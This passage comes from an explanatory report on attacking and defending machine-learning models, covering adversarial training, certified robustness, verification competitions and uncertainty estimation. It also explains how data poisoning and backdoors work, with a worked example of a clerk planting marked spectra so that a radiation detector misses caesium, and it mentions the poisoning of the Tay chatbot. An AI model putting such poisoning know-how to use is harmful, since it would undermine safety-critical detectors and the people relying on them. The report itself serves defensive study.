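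The most relevant evidence comes from *Gray Swan Factory*, in which Hakim and Agrawal (2026) tried to generate plausible storms that planners have never seen. They used NeuralGCM, a model that solves the standard equations of air motion and adds a learned correction for processes the equations leave out. Hurricane Fiona travelled north to Nova Scotia in 2022. When Hakim and Agrawal made small, deliberately chosen changes to the conditions 48 hours earlier, the model's forecast storm turned west into the US coast, much as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. It was also stronger, with its central pressure falling to 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast. The same method turned four other ordinary hurricanes into storms like Sandy. They also ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size to Fiona's starting conditions, and none came close to producing such a storm.

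This suggests that even a partly learned model can be sensitive to chosen changes. It doesn't establish how the real atmosphere would behave. The grid was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and the search could have exploited errors in the learned correction. Two finer versions of the model, each with its own learned part, also produced the storm from the same starting conditions, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one version. But Hakim and Agrawal have not yet tried those conditions in a high-resolution physics-based model. The altered forecast was also near the limit of past weather. At one point, the air about 5.5 km up was at −22°C, slightly colder than a nearby station's record low for that time of year.

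GenCast's largest errors are harder to attribute to the atmosphere's sensitivity to small changes. At the maximum noise level, the attack added an average of about as much wind to the forecasts for 100 places, including inland cities such as Leipzig, as a weak hurricane has at its peak. In the real atmosphere, a barely measurable change probably couldn't add that much wind within two days in nearly every place.

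Running the altered analyses through a physics-based model would help distinguish between the two explanations. If it also forecast the false storm, the false data would cause the same error in any good model, and a second model would offer little protection. If it forecast normal weather, the disagreement could serve as a warning. Imgrund and colleagues point out that checking only forecasts of extreme weather would miss disasters that tampering had hidden, because a forecast of normal weather would not trigger the check. Running both models every day would avoid that problem. Disagreement would still not prove tampering, since learned models sometimes forecast extremes earlier than physics-based ones.

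### Training on the worst changes

Adversarial training prepares a model for the attacks it may face:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The inner part of the formula searches for the changes that raise the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to handle them. AGAT's formula for rotations and other natural changes has the same structure, but here the search can alter each pixel separately. The search is approximate and usually takes ten steps, so each round of training requires about nine times as much computation as normal.

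*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a Livermore study, examined whether larger models and more data would solve the problem of tampered inputs. It used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as horses and ships. The best models classify nearly 100% of the unaltered pictures correctly. In the tests, an attacker could change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the best earlier model classified 71% of the pictures correctly.

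They trained models with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable numbers on up to 100 million artificial pictures, and fitted the results to

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of adjustable numbers, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that the fit supplies. Larger N and D shrink the first two terms, but E remains however much anyone spends. B and E also depend on the quality of the artificial pictures.

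Their best model used 300 million pictures and reached 74%. The formula predicted a ceiling near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect data. Reaching that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered pictures that fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy under the attack would also level off near the predicted ceiling of about 90%. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, and the benchmark counted a reasonable answer as an error. Testers at the crossing could make the same mistake if a smuggler's shielding stops all the gamma rays that would identify his source. No model could then find the source in the spectrum, and the agency would need another instrument, such as an X-ray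 scanner.

Accuracy measured under attack depends on the strength of the attack. For their scaling study, Bartoldson and colleagues used an attack that needs less compute than AutoAttack and typically gives accuracies about one percentage point higher. A stronger attack than AutoAttack could give lower accuracies, so only a mathematical proof can guarantee a minimum accuracy.

Adversarial training also usually reduces accuracy on untampered data. In the corruption tests described earlier, adversarial logit pairing made more errors on clean pictures than ordinary training did. Raff and colleagues explain that an ordinary model gains accuracy from weak patterns that usually hold but that an attacker can easily reverse, and that a robust model doesn't use these patterns. At the crossing, for example, a few faint secondary peaks might help identify a source, but a small change could erase them.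 For weather models, Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training to require too much computation or to make the forecasts worse.

### How a few records can plant a failure

Poisoning can reduce a model's overall accuracy or make it fail on a few chosen cases. A third kind, backdoor poisoning, trains the model to give a certain output whenever the input contains a particular marker. The Sandia paper describes a demonstration in which a sticker makes a model misread a stop sign. This kind of attack requires access to both the training data and the later input.

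Suppose the library has 100,000 spectra, and the clerk adds 50 caesium spectra labelled "harmless". Each added spectrum has a small extra peak at an energy where none of the original spectra has one. Later the smuggler packs his caesium with something that produces the same peak.

If the model would otherwise give these spectra a 99% probability of being dangerous, each false record has a loss of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 under the usual logarithmic loss. Training can remove nearly all of this loss by teaching the model to associate the extra peak with the label "harmless". The false records make up only 0.05% of the library, but no genuine spectrum contains the peak, so they are the only evidence about what it means. Adding a million more genuine spectra without the peak would not change that. The technician's accidental mislabelling is different because the library also contains correctly labelled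 spectra that look the same as his wrongly filed caesium spectra, and these provide evidence against the wrong labels.

An ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor, because untampered test spectra don't contain the marker. Confident learning, the label-checking method described earlier, could also miss it. If the false records are spread across the library, every model it trains learns to associate the marker with the false label, so the models' predictions match the false labels.

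Attackers who can't choose the labels can still use a clean-label attack, in which they alter the training inputs and leave the labels correct. An expert who reviews the labels therefore finds nothing wrong.

Datanami's *LLNL Researcher's Conference Papers Highlight Importance of Data Security to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a Livermore experiment on data poisoning by Kailkhura and colleagues at Tulane University and IBM. They changed training data in ways people could not notice, aiming to lower certified accuracy, the share of cases where a model's answer is correct and a proof guarantees that small changes to the input won't alter it. In several tests, the average certified accuracy for an entire class fell to zero, even when the victim used training methods designed to provide such guarantees. Developers who rely on a proof about a finished model therefore still have to protect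 its training data.

The same article reports on a way to measure how much each training record contributes. A record's Shapley value is

the average, over all possible orders of adding the records, of [ score just after adding it − score just before ]

Even ten records can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so Kailkhura and a second group of colleagues approximated the value with a simpler model that classifies each case by its nearest neighbours. The approximation accurately identified records with noisy labels, but it would not necessarily find a backdoor. If the score comes from untampered test spectra, the clerk's 50 records hardly affect it, so they would look useless rather than harmful.

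### How few attacks are on record

Looking for real attacks, Raff and colleagues started from a public list kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and chose eight cases that people had presented as practical or real. Most were demonstrations by researchers or weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the company concerned. Only one was a confirmed crime against a learned system. Thieves in China used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a tax office's facial recognition, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. In another case, researchers showed that adding certain text strings to malicious files made the antivirus program Cylance accept them.

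The review left out attacks that people had carried out without algorithms. For example, Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, by teaching it to write racist messages.

Weather services have suffered conventional cyberattacks, which do not require fooling a forecasting model. Arif and colleagues report that in September 2014 hackers compromised four websites of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and temporarily disrupted its satellite images.

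None of these cases is later than 2023. Attacks may be more common than this short list suggests, because a successful evasion looks like a correct prediction until someone checks.

### When ordinary security is the cheaper defence

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations do not need robust models, because they are unlikely targets or can protect themselves more cheaply. In their calculation, an ordinary model has accuracy A, a robust one has accuracy A − z, and a fraction p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worthwhile if

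p × c_a × (A − z) > (1 − p) × c_n × z

The left side is the loss the robust model prevents, and the right side is the loss from its extra errors on untampered inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition becomes z < pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate on untampered inputs. Few robust models are that close in accuracy to their ordinary counterparts, and training one can cost over 100 times as much.

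The result changes when a successful attack is much worse than an ordinary error. At the crossing, a miss counts as a loss of 10,000 units and a false alarm as a loss of 10. A robust model that wrongly flags one more harmless vehicle in every hundred adds a loss of about 10,000 units per 100,000 vehicles, so it is worthwhile if it stops more than one additional source in that traffic. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, attacks would have to make up about 1% of the traffic to justify the same drop in accuracy.

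Researchers have to weigh a robust model against other defences. Raff and colleagues recommend limiting who can use a model, adding rules that are hard to evade, replacing the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and auditing a random sample of predictions. Against poisoning, they recommend digitally signing each record together with its label, so that the signature no longer matches if anyone changes either of them. The curators can then return to an earlier, clean version of the data.

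Most of this suits the crossing. A smuggler learns one result per trip and risks arrest each time, so he can't test thousands of loads. Signatures would stop an outsider from changing the library, and requiring a second person to approve each new record would make the clerk's fraud harder. Audits help less because attacks may be rare. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that attacks occur less than once in 100,000 vehicles would require inspectors to open about 300,000 randomly chosen vehicles and find no attacks.

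These controls are weaker in an open sensor network. A signature proves that a reading came from a certain satellite and hasn't been changed since, but the satellite's operator can sign a false reading. Imgrund and colleagues include such an operator, acting for a hostile state, among the possible attackers. Using only trusted satellites would reduce the risk but could also make every forecast worse. Access control doesn't help when the model is already public. A weather centre can compare overlapping instruments, though, and it learns within days whether a forecast was wrong. That feedback would limit a long campaign of tampering but would come too late if an attacker hid a single hurricane from the forecast.

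Signing and versioning a shared scientific database protects its records from later changes, but not from false records that a contributor submits. The harm those false records can do depends largely on whether someone can repeat the measurement. If a laboratory can cheaply remeasure a compound before acting on a prediction, even a successful attack wastes only some time and money. A measurement from a fusion shot or a rare patient may be impossible to repeat, in which case curators have to rely on the instrument's raw files and on records from independent groups.

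Raff and colleagues consider poisoning unrealistic for most organisations, partly because an attacker who has to change a lot of data would find easier ways to do harm. That argument is weaker for a backdoor that needs only a few records. They make exceptions to their general advice for governments, their suppliers, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products, which they say should assess their models for attacks and make the riskiest ones more robust. Cylance's customers had the program on their own computers, where anyone could study it, so robust training was one of the few defences left.

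A border agency, which belongs to the government group, should first secure its library and network, since an intruder who can edit the model's output has no reason to disguise a spectrum. It should then pay skilled people to try to get test sources past the detector, giving them the model and a range of shielding. Each success would give the agency a load to study and defend against. If every attempt failed, the agency would know only that these people had not found a way to evade the detector.

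## Mathematical proofs of robustness and their limits

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attackers searched badly, and the test result looks the same either way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of whose developers claimed robustness against attackers who know the whole model. Seven relied on disrupting the calculation attackers use to work out which way to change an input. Athalye and colleagues got around the disruption, defeating six of the seven completely and the other partly.

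Suppose the border model's developers round every count to the nearest ten before it enters the model. Changing a count from 52 to 53 then has no effect, so an attacker who searches for helpful small changes finds none. But the attacker can run the model with the rounding in place and calculate the direction of each change as if the rounding weren't there. This approximation is close enough for the attack to work. Athalye and colleagues used this method, among others.

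They also listed five warning signs of such defences. One is that random guessing finds successful attacks when a guided search doesn't. Other researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that flawed defences don't always show them. Because an attacker needs only one method that works, a defender needs a proof that rules out every method, including those nobody has invented yet.

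### Proving something about every input in a set

A certificate consists of a set S of inputs and a proof that the model's output has some property P for all of them:

for every x in S, f(x) has property P

At the crossing, S might contain every spectrum within five counts per channel of a recorded caesium spectrum, and P might be that the alarm sounds. With 1,000 channels and 11 possible counts in each, S has 11¹⁰⁰⁰ members. That is too many to test one by one, so the proof has to cover them all at once.

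The simplest way to prove robustness is to calculate with intervals. Suppose an alarm sounds when the score 2a − 3b + 1 is positive, where a can vary within 1 ± 0.1 and b within 0.2 ± 0.1. The score is lowest when a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, which gives 1.8 − 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. It is highest when a is 1.1 and b is 0.1, which gives 2.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 2.9. The score is therefore always positive, so no change within these ranges can silence the alarm.

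A program can pass intervals through a whole network in this way, one layer after another. The bounds are always valid but can become very loose. Many networks use a function called a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose z lies between −1 and 3, and the output is ReLU(z) − 0.5z. ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 3, and 0.5z lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so interval arithmetic puts the output between −1.5 and 3.5. The true range is only 0 to 1.5. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, although both depend on the same z, and the lower bound of −1.5 would need z to be at most 0 in the first term and 3 in the second.

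Linear relaxation keeps that connection by trapping the ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75z + 0.75, for any α from 0 to 1

Subtracting 0.5z gives

(α − 0.5)z ≤ output ≤ 0.25z + 0.75

The right side is at most 1.5. If α is 0.5, the left side is 0, so the lines give the exact range. If α is 1, the lower bound is −0.5, which is valid but looser, so searching for a good α can tighten the bound.

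*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a program that calculates such bounds for many network designs. Kailkhura helped develop it. In one mode, the program works backwards from the output, replacing each function with its straight lines until the bounds depend only on the original inputs.

Another program, α,β-CROWN, uses auto_LiRPA and searches for the best lines. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into a case where z is negative and a case where it is positive. The ReLU is exactly a straight line in each case. Every split can double the number of cases, so 50 undecided ReLUs could produce more than 10¹⁵ of them. The program can usually discard many early, but some proofs never finish because too many cases remain.

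Developers can also train a network to have good bounds:

minimise over θ the average of [ upper bound on L(f_θ(x′), y) for all x′ in S ]

where S is the set of allowed changes to each training input. Adversarial training relies on an attack that may miss the worst change, so it can underestimate the worst loss. Certified training can only overestimate it. This pushes the network towards functions that are easy to bound, which are often less accurate.

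### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing doesn't require any analysis of the network's structure. A program adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most likely answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

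r = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16.

The formula comes from a limit on how much a shift can change the two probabilities. Moving the input by r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. For any model, this lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ each. A shift of 1.16 is 2.33 standard deviations, which could bring both Φ⁻¹ values to zero and both probabilities to 0.5. After any smaller shift, the original answer is still the most probable.

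Nobody can calculate p_A and p_B exactly for a large network, so the program estimates them from noisy copies of the input, using a lower confidence limit for p_A and an upper one for p_B. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.75. If 10,000 copies agree, the radius is 1.60. The 99.9% accounts only for random sampling error. For each input, the program has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstating the radius, so among 100,000 vehicles up to about 100 certificates could be wrong. The 99.9% isn't the probability that the answer is correct, and it doesn't guarantee how many future predictions will be correct.

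The certificate applies to the vote, so the agency would have to run the model many times for each vehicle. More noise can increase the radius, but it also hides faint peaks. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) reports that ordinary training reached 92.7% accuracy on one class of pictures in CIFAR-10, while three methods that prepare a model for smoothing reached between 79.5% and 88.8%.

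Smoothing also gives weak protection when an attacker can change every value. A radius of 1.16 covers a change of up to 1.16 in one channel, but only 0.037 in each of 1,000 channels at once. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a proof that better calculation can't fix this if the certificate uses only the model's answers to noisy inputs. The largest change such a certificate can cover in every value shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values.

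### What verifiers have proved

For years, researchers have tested verifiers on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation and scores five possible turn instructions. The standard test checks whether the networks obey ten rules. Four rules apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. In the first attempts, checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

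*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs answered all 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the networks obeyed the rule in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific situation in which a network breaks a rule, so engineers can check whether the network or the rule is at fault.

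α,β-CROWN won the competition in 2026 and had also won the previous year, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table shows some of its results.

| Network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 139 | 47 | 0 |
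| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The power-grid networks, from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, predict good settings for a grid, which operators normally find with a slower optimisation program. The verifier has to prove that, for any demand within a given range, the predicted settings don't violate physical limits by more than a stated tolerance. These limits cover the balance of power at each point, the flow through each line, generator output and voltage. The results are promising for networks with up to 680,000 parameters. But the designers admit that their changes in demand don't exactly follow physical laws, and they chose the ranges and tolerances so that a simple attack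 would fail. The 62 proofs therefore don't mean that the predicted settings would stay within tolerance for 90% of realistic questions about a grid.

The drone test uses a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of the drone a number, similar to its energy. If the controller always makes this number fall, the drone settles down. This property is more useful than stability against small changes in one input, because it concerns what the drone does over time. However, the test replaces the equations of flight with a small network trained to imitate them. The proof applies to that imitation, so engineers still have to show how far the real drone can depart from it. The whole test network has only 275 parameters, and only two of the competing programs proved any of its properties.

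None of the competition's 2026 tests involved a surrogate for a fusion, weather or materials simulation. The network that predicted ignition at Livermore had only eight adjustable physical inputs, so robustness proofs may be feasible for models like it. They would be much harder for GenCast, which has millions of input values.

### How many images get a certificate

Certified accuracy counts only the correct answers that come with a proof. Kailkhura reports certified accuracies of about 32% on CIFAR-10 and 13–16% on ImageNet for three network designs. The ImageNet figures probably come from a reduced version of the dataset, since Xu and colleagues say they tested on Tiny ImageNet and Downscaled ImageNet. The results were notable at the time because earlier methods couldn't handle such complicated networks or so many classes.

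Ladner and colleagues report newer figures for networks trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each image.

| Pictures | Largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
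| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Making robustness provable lowers accuracy. The standard network certified against changes of up to 8/255 classifies 57.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The best adversarially trained model in Bartoldson and colleagues' Livermore study got 74% right under attacks of the same size. A stronger attack might lower that 74%, whereas no attack within the 8/255 limit can push the certified network below 35.5%. But even with that guarantee, a network that misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered pictures is useless for most purposes.

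The two networks tested at 2/255 show that larger networks can be harder to verify. The wide one has a lower certified accuracy, but the verifier also ran out of time on more than twice as many pictures. If all of those were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network may be more robust, but nobody can currently prove it with this much computing time. Across all six networks in the study, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time, using almost 35 days of computing on one machine.

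Verifiers can sometimes handle networks as large as VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 questions about VGG16 let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters because their designers made them unusually small so that verifiers might be able to handle them.

### Mistakes in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, and one from α,β-CROWN. They recorded none from Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

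Organisers can catch a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the test's designers had removed the pictures they could successfully attack, so a faulty program that reported everything as proved could also have scored 200. ACT's result may be correct, but it needs independent checking. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to write out its proof so that another program can check it.

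Many proofs also treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a result very close to the threshold can change with the software or chip. The agency should require a margin above the alarm threshold and verify the version of the model it runs.

### When a valid proof gives little protection

A proof covers only the changes in its set. A 3% drift in the border detector's gain changes some counts by far more than five, so a certificate for changes of up to five counts per channel doesn't cover it. The agency could instead define the set as gains from 0.97 to 1.03 and use a verifier to prove that the alarm sounds at every gain in that range. This set is more relevant because it describes a real fault, and it is probably easier to search because it varies one number instead of making 1,000 independent changes.

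One competition test involves a realistic disturbance, a camera moving around a room, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by only 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but a real robot's camera would leave the tested range almost immediately. In another test, a learned generator produces slanted handwritten digits, and the verifier proved that a classifier reads them correctly in 64 of 72 cases. Those proofs apply to real handwriting only if the generator can produce the slants that people write.

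Proving that an answer is stable also doesn't prove it correct. A model that calls every vehicle harmless is perfectly stable. In testing, certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but nobody knows the right answer for a new vehicle. If the model mistakes a shielded source for tiles, a large radius means only that similar spectra would lead to the same mistake. Mehra and colleagues mention an attack that exploits this by making a large change to an input, so that the model gives a wrong answer with a misleading certificate.

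Their own attack corrupts the training data. It solves two nested problems:

choose u to minimise R(θ*), where θ* minimises L_robust(clean data and u; θ)

Here u is the set of poisoned training pictures, R is the average certified radius for the class under attack, and L_robust is the loss that the victim's robust training method minimises. The attacker repeatedly predicts how the victim will train and adjusts the pictures to shrink the resulting radius. This is a clean-label attack, meaning the labels stay correct.

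Poison designed for ordinary training reduced the accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class from 92.7% to 0.4%, but it had little effect on models trained for smoothing. Poison designed for those models reduced the class's average certified radius by more than 30%. It also worked when the victim used a different training method or network. According to a news account, this Livermore experiment reduced certified accuracy for a whole class to zero in several tests. Both figures can be right, because certified accuracy depends on the radius the tester requires. If every radius fell from 1.0 to 0.7, the average would drop by 30%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.8 would drop from 100% to zero.

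The poisoned model's certificates are still valid but guarantee less, and a developer who has no clean model for comparison may not realise that anyone has interfered. A backdoor can also fall outside what the certificates cover. A proof about ordinary caesium spectra doesn't apply to the smuggler's extra peak if that peak is larger than the changes in the set.

### Whether "foolproof" is the right word

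Kailkhura calls Livermore's certified models "foolproof" and gives the example of guaranteeing that a self-driving car will always stop at a stop sign. In the project summary, Kailkhura describes progress towards models that are "foolproof to intentional perturbations". The word is fair for a single correctly classified picture with a valid certificate, because nothing in the set of changes the certificate covers can fool the model, however much computing power an attacker has.

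The word is far too strong as a description of a whole system. About two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 test pictures had no such guarantee. Livermore researchers also used a light projector to hide a coffee cup from an object detector, and projected light can change pixels by much more than a few steps of brightness. To guarantee that a car stops, a proof would have to cover projected light, stickers and snow for every sign the car might meet, and the brakes would have to work. The slides also apply the word to complex natural changes and shifts in scientific data, but their certified accuracies cover only small pixel changes and word substitutions.

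The border agency would do better to ask the supplier for the exact set of changes covered, the property proved, the share of test spectra with a proof, and the name of the verifier. A small network with a proof for every detector gain from 0.97 to 1.03 could be more useful than a large one with certificates for changes that neither a detector nor a smuggler would make. Some spectra will still have no certificate, perhaps because the verifier ran out of time or because the model may be close to changing its answer. The agency needs a rule for what to do with the vehicles that produced those spectra.

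## Deciding when a prediction should be withheld

When a verifier can't confirm or reject the model's answer for a spectrum, the agency can still estimate how likely that answer is to be wrong. If that chance is too high, the agency can abstain, which means withholding the answer and passing the vehicle to a person or another instrument. But the usual estimates are least reliable on unfamiliar vehicles, where the agency needs them most.

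### Uncertainty that more data can and cannot reduce

Suppose a faint caesium source adds 20 counts to a group of channels that would otherwise hold about 400. Chance alone moves the 400 up or down by about 20, so nobody can reliably tell from this spectrum whether the source is there, however large the library. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data can't reduce. More measurement can still help, because if the lorry stands at the detector 16 times as long, the source adds 320 counts to a background that varies by only about 80.

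Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data. If the library holds only three tile spectra, many models fit them equally well but produce different predictions for the next lorry carrying tiles. More tile spectra would reduce these differences.

A useful estimate of either kind has to be calibrated. Testers usually sort predictions into bins by their stated confidence and calculate

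calibration error = sum over bins of [ share of predictions in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence| ]

If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 predictions and 850 are right, its calibration error is 0.05. But a model that gave every vehicle at the crossing the same 0.0001 probability of danger would have almost no calibration error and still be useless, because the estimates also have to separate doubtful cases from safe ones.

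### When models agree on a wrong answer

A deep ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately from different random starting values. If each network predicts a number along with a variance for the noise, then

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their predictions

The average of the networks' predicted variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between their predictions estimates the epistemic uncertainty. If two networks predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the combined prediction is 12 with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5.

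A full Bayesian calculation would average a network's predictions over every possible setting of its parameters, weighting each setting by how plausible the data make it. That is impractical for large networks, so developers approximate it. In Monte Carlo dropout, a program repeats a prediction many times, switching off random neurons each time, and measures the spread of the results. A Gaussian process, which suits smaller data sets, assumes that similar inputs have similar answers, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the training cases. The choice between methods often depends on how much computation they need. *BLIPs* (2025) notes that an ensemble's computation grows in proportion to its size, and that for the largest pre-trained models developers may have only one network to work with.

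*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared methods for estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data. The photographs were distorted in 16 ways at five strengths, and calibration worsened as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all of a network's scores by one constant chosen on held-out data, worked well on undistorted photographs but much less well on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles did best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

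Ensembles of scientific models can also fail. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained networks to predict the energies of carbon structures and the forces on their atoms. They built ensembles of 100 models in four ways, then stretched and compressed perfect crystals by up to 10%. As the errors grew, the spread between models often levelled off or even shrank. For diamond, most of the reference energies lay outside the ensembles' one-standard-deviation bands. The predicted energy flattened as the crystal stretched, when it should have risen.

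The training data included hundreds of diamond structures, but the atoms' surroundings in the tested crystals barely overlapped with those in training. Models that share training data can extrapolate in the same wrong way, and their agreement then wrongly suggests that the prediction is reliable.

The type of shift also matters. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), ensembles were almost as well calibrated on new atomic systems as on familiar ones, but far too confident about energies beyond the training range.

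Correcting uncertainty estimates can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) describes an ensemble whose uncertainty grew about tenfold with the size of the simulated crystal. A correction removed most of this trend, but it also narrowed the gap in uncertainty between ordinary crystals and crystals with a missing atom, which were not in the ensemble's training data.

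### Setting an interval from past errors

Split conformal prediction estimates uncertainty from the model's errors on labelled cases kept out of training. Suppose a model estimates the strength of a radioactive source, and the developers test it on 99 such cases. For 90% coverage, they use the 90th smallest absolute error as the half-width of every prediction interval. If that error is 4 units and the model next predicts 30, the interval runs from 26 to 34.

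The new case also has an error, not yet known. If all 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and if it is, the interval contains the true value. This argument makes no assumption about the model or the distribution of its errors, so it holds even for a poor model, though the intervals will be wide.

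The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. For a particular calibration set of 99 cases, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Coverage can also be far below 90% for shielded sources if it is higher for everything else.

The guarantee disappears when the new cases are harder than the old ones. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the half-width is about 1.645. If the standard deviation doubles, the interval extends only 0.82 standard deviations either side of the prediction, and its coverage is

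2Φ(1.645 / 2) − 1 ≈ 59%

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The program would still label the interval "90%".

Exchangeability can fail even without new kinds of case. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines with 95% intervals. Split conformal prediction covered 96% of readings from new engines when they calibrated on engines that the model had not trained on. Coverage fell to 90% overall, and from 90% to 78% in the worst-covered band of remaining life, when they split individual readings at random, so that the same engine could be in both training and calibration. The model's errors were smaller on engines it had trained on, so the calibration errors were too small to represent those on new engines.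 For the same reason, the agency should keep all spectra of one lorry on the same side of the split when it divides the library.

### Giving more weight to relevant errors

Weighted conformal prediction is meant to restore the coverage guarantee under a covariate shift. Each calibration error and the new case get an importance weight, P_new(x) / P_old(x). The interval's half-width is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, which includes the new case's weight.

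If all 99 calibration cases and the new case have a weight of 1, the method again uses the 90th smallest error. But if the new case has a weight of 12, the total weight is 111 and the target is 99.9. The calibration cases supply only 99, so no finite interval is wide enough, and the method abstains.

The ratio is hardest to estimate for the cases that make it necessary. If the library has almost no tile spectra, P_old is close to zero, and a tiny error in it greatly changes the weight. *CrystalJev* (2026), a method for choosing which candidate materials to calculate next, estimates the ratio with a classifier and then caps the weights at their 99th percentile. The cap stops a few cases from dominating the result, but it understates how unusual those cases are.

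Lawal and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction and 11 other methods on seven engineering data sets. In the mild shift, the new cases overlapped with the old ones but occurred in different proportions. The hard shifts included concrete older than any in the training data and an engine fault absent from that data. This table shows the average share of true values inside the 95% intervals for six of the methods.

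| Method | Random test | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
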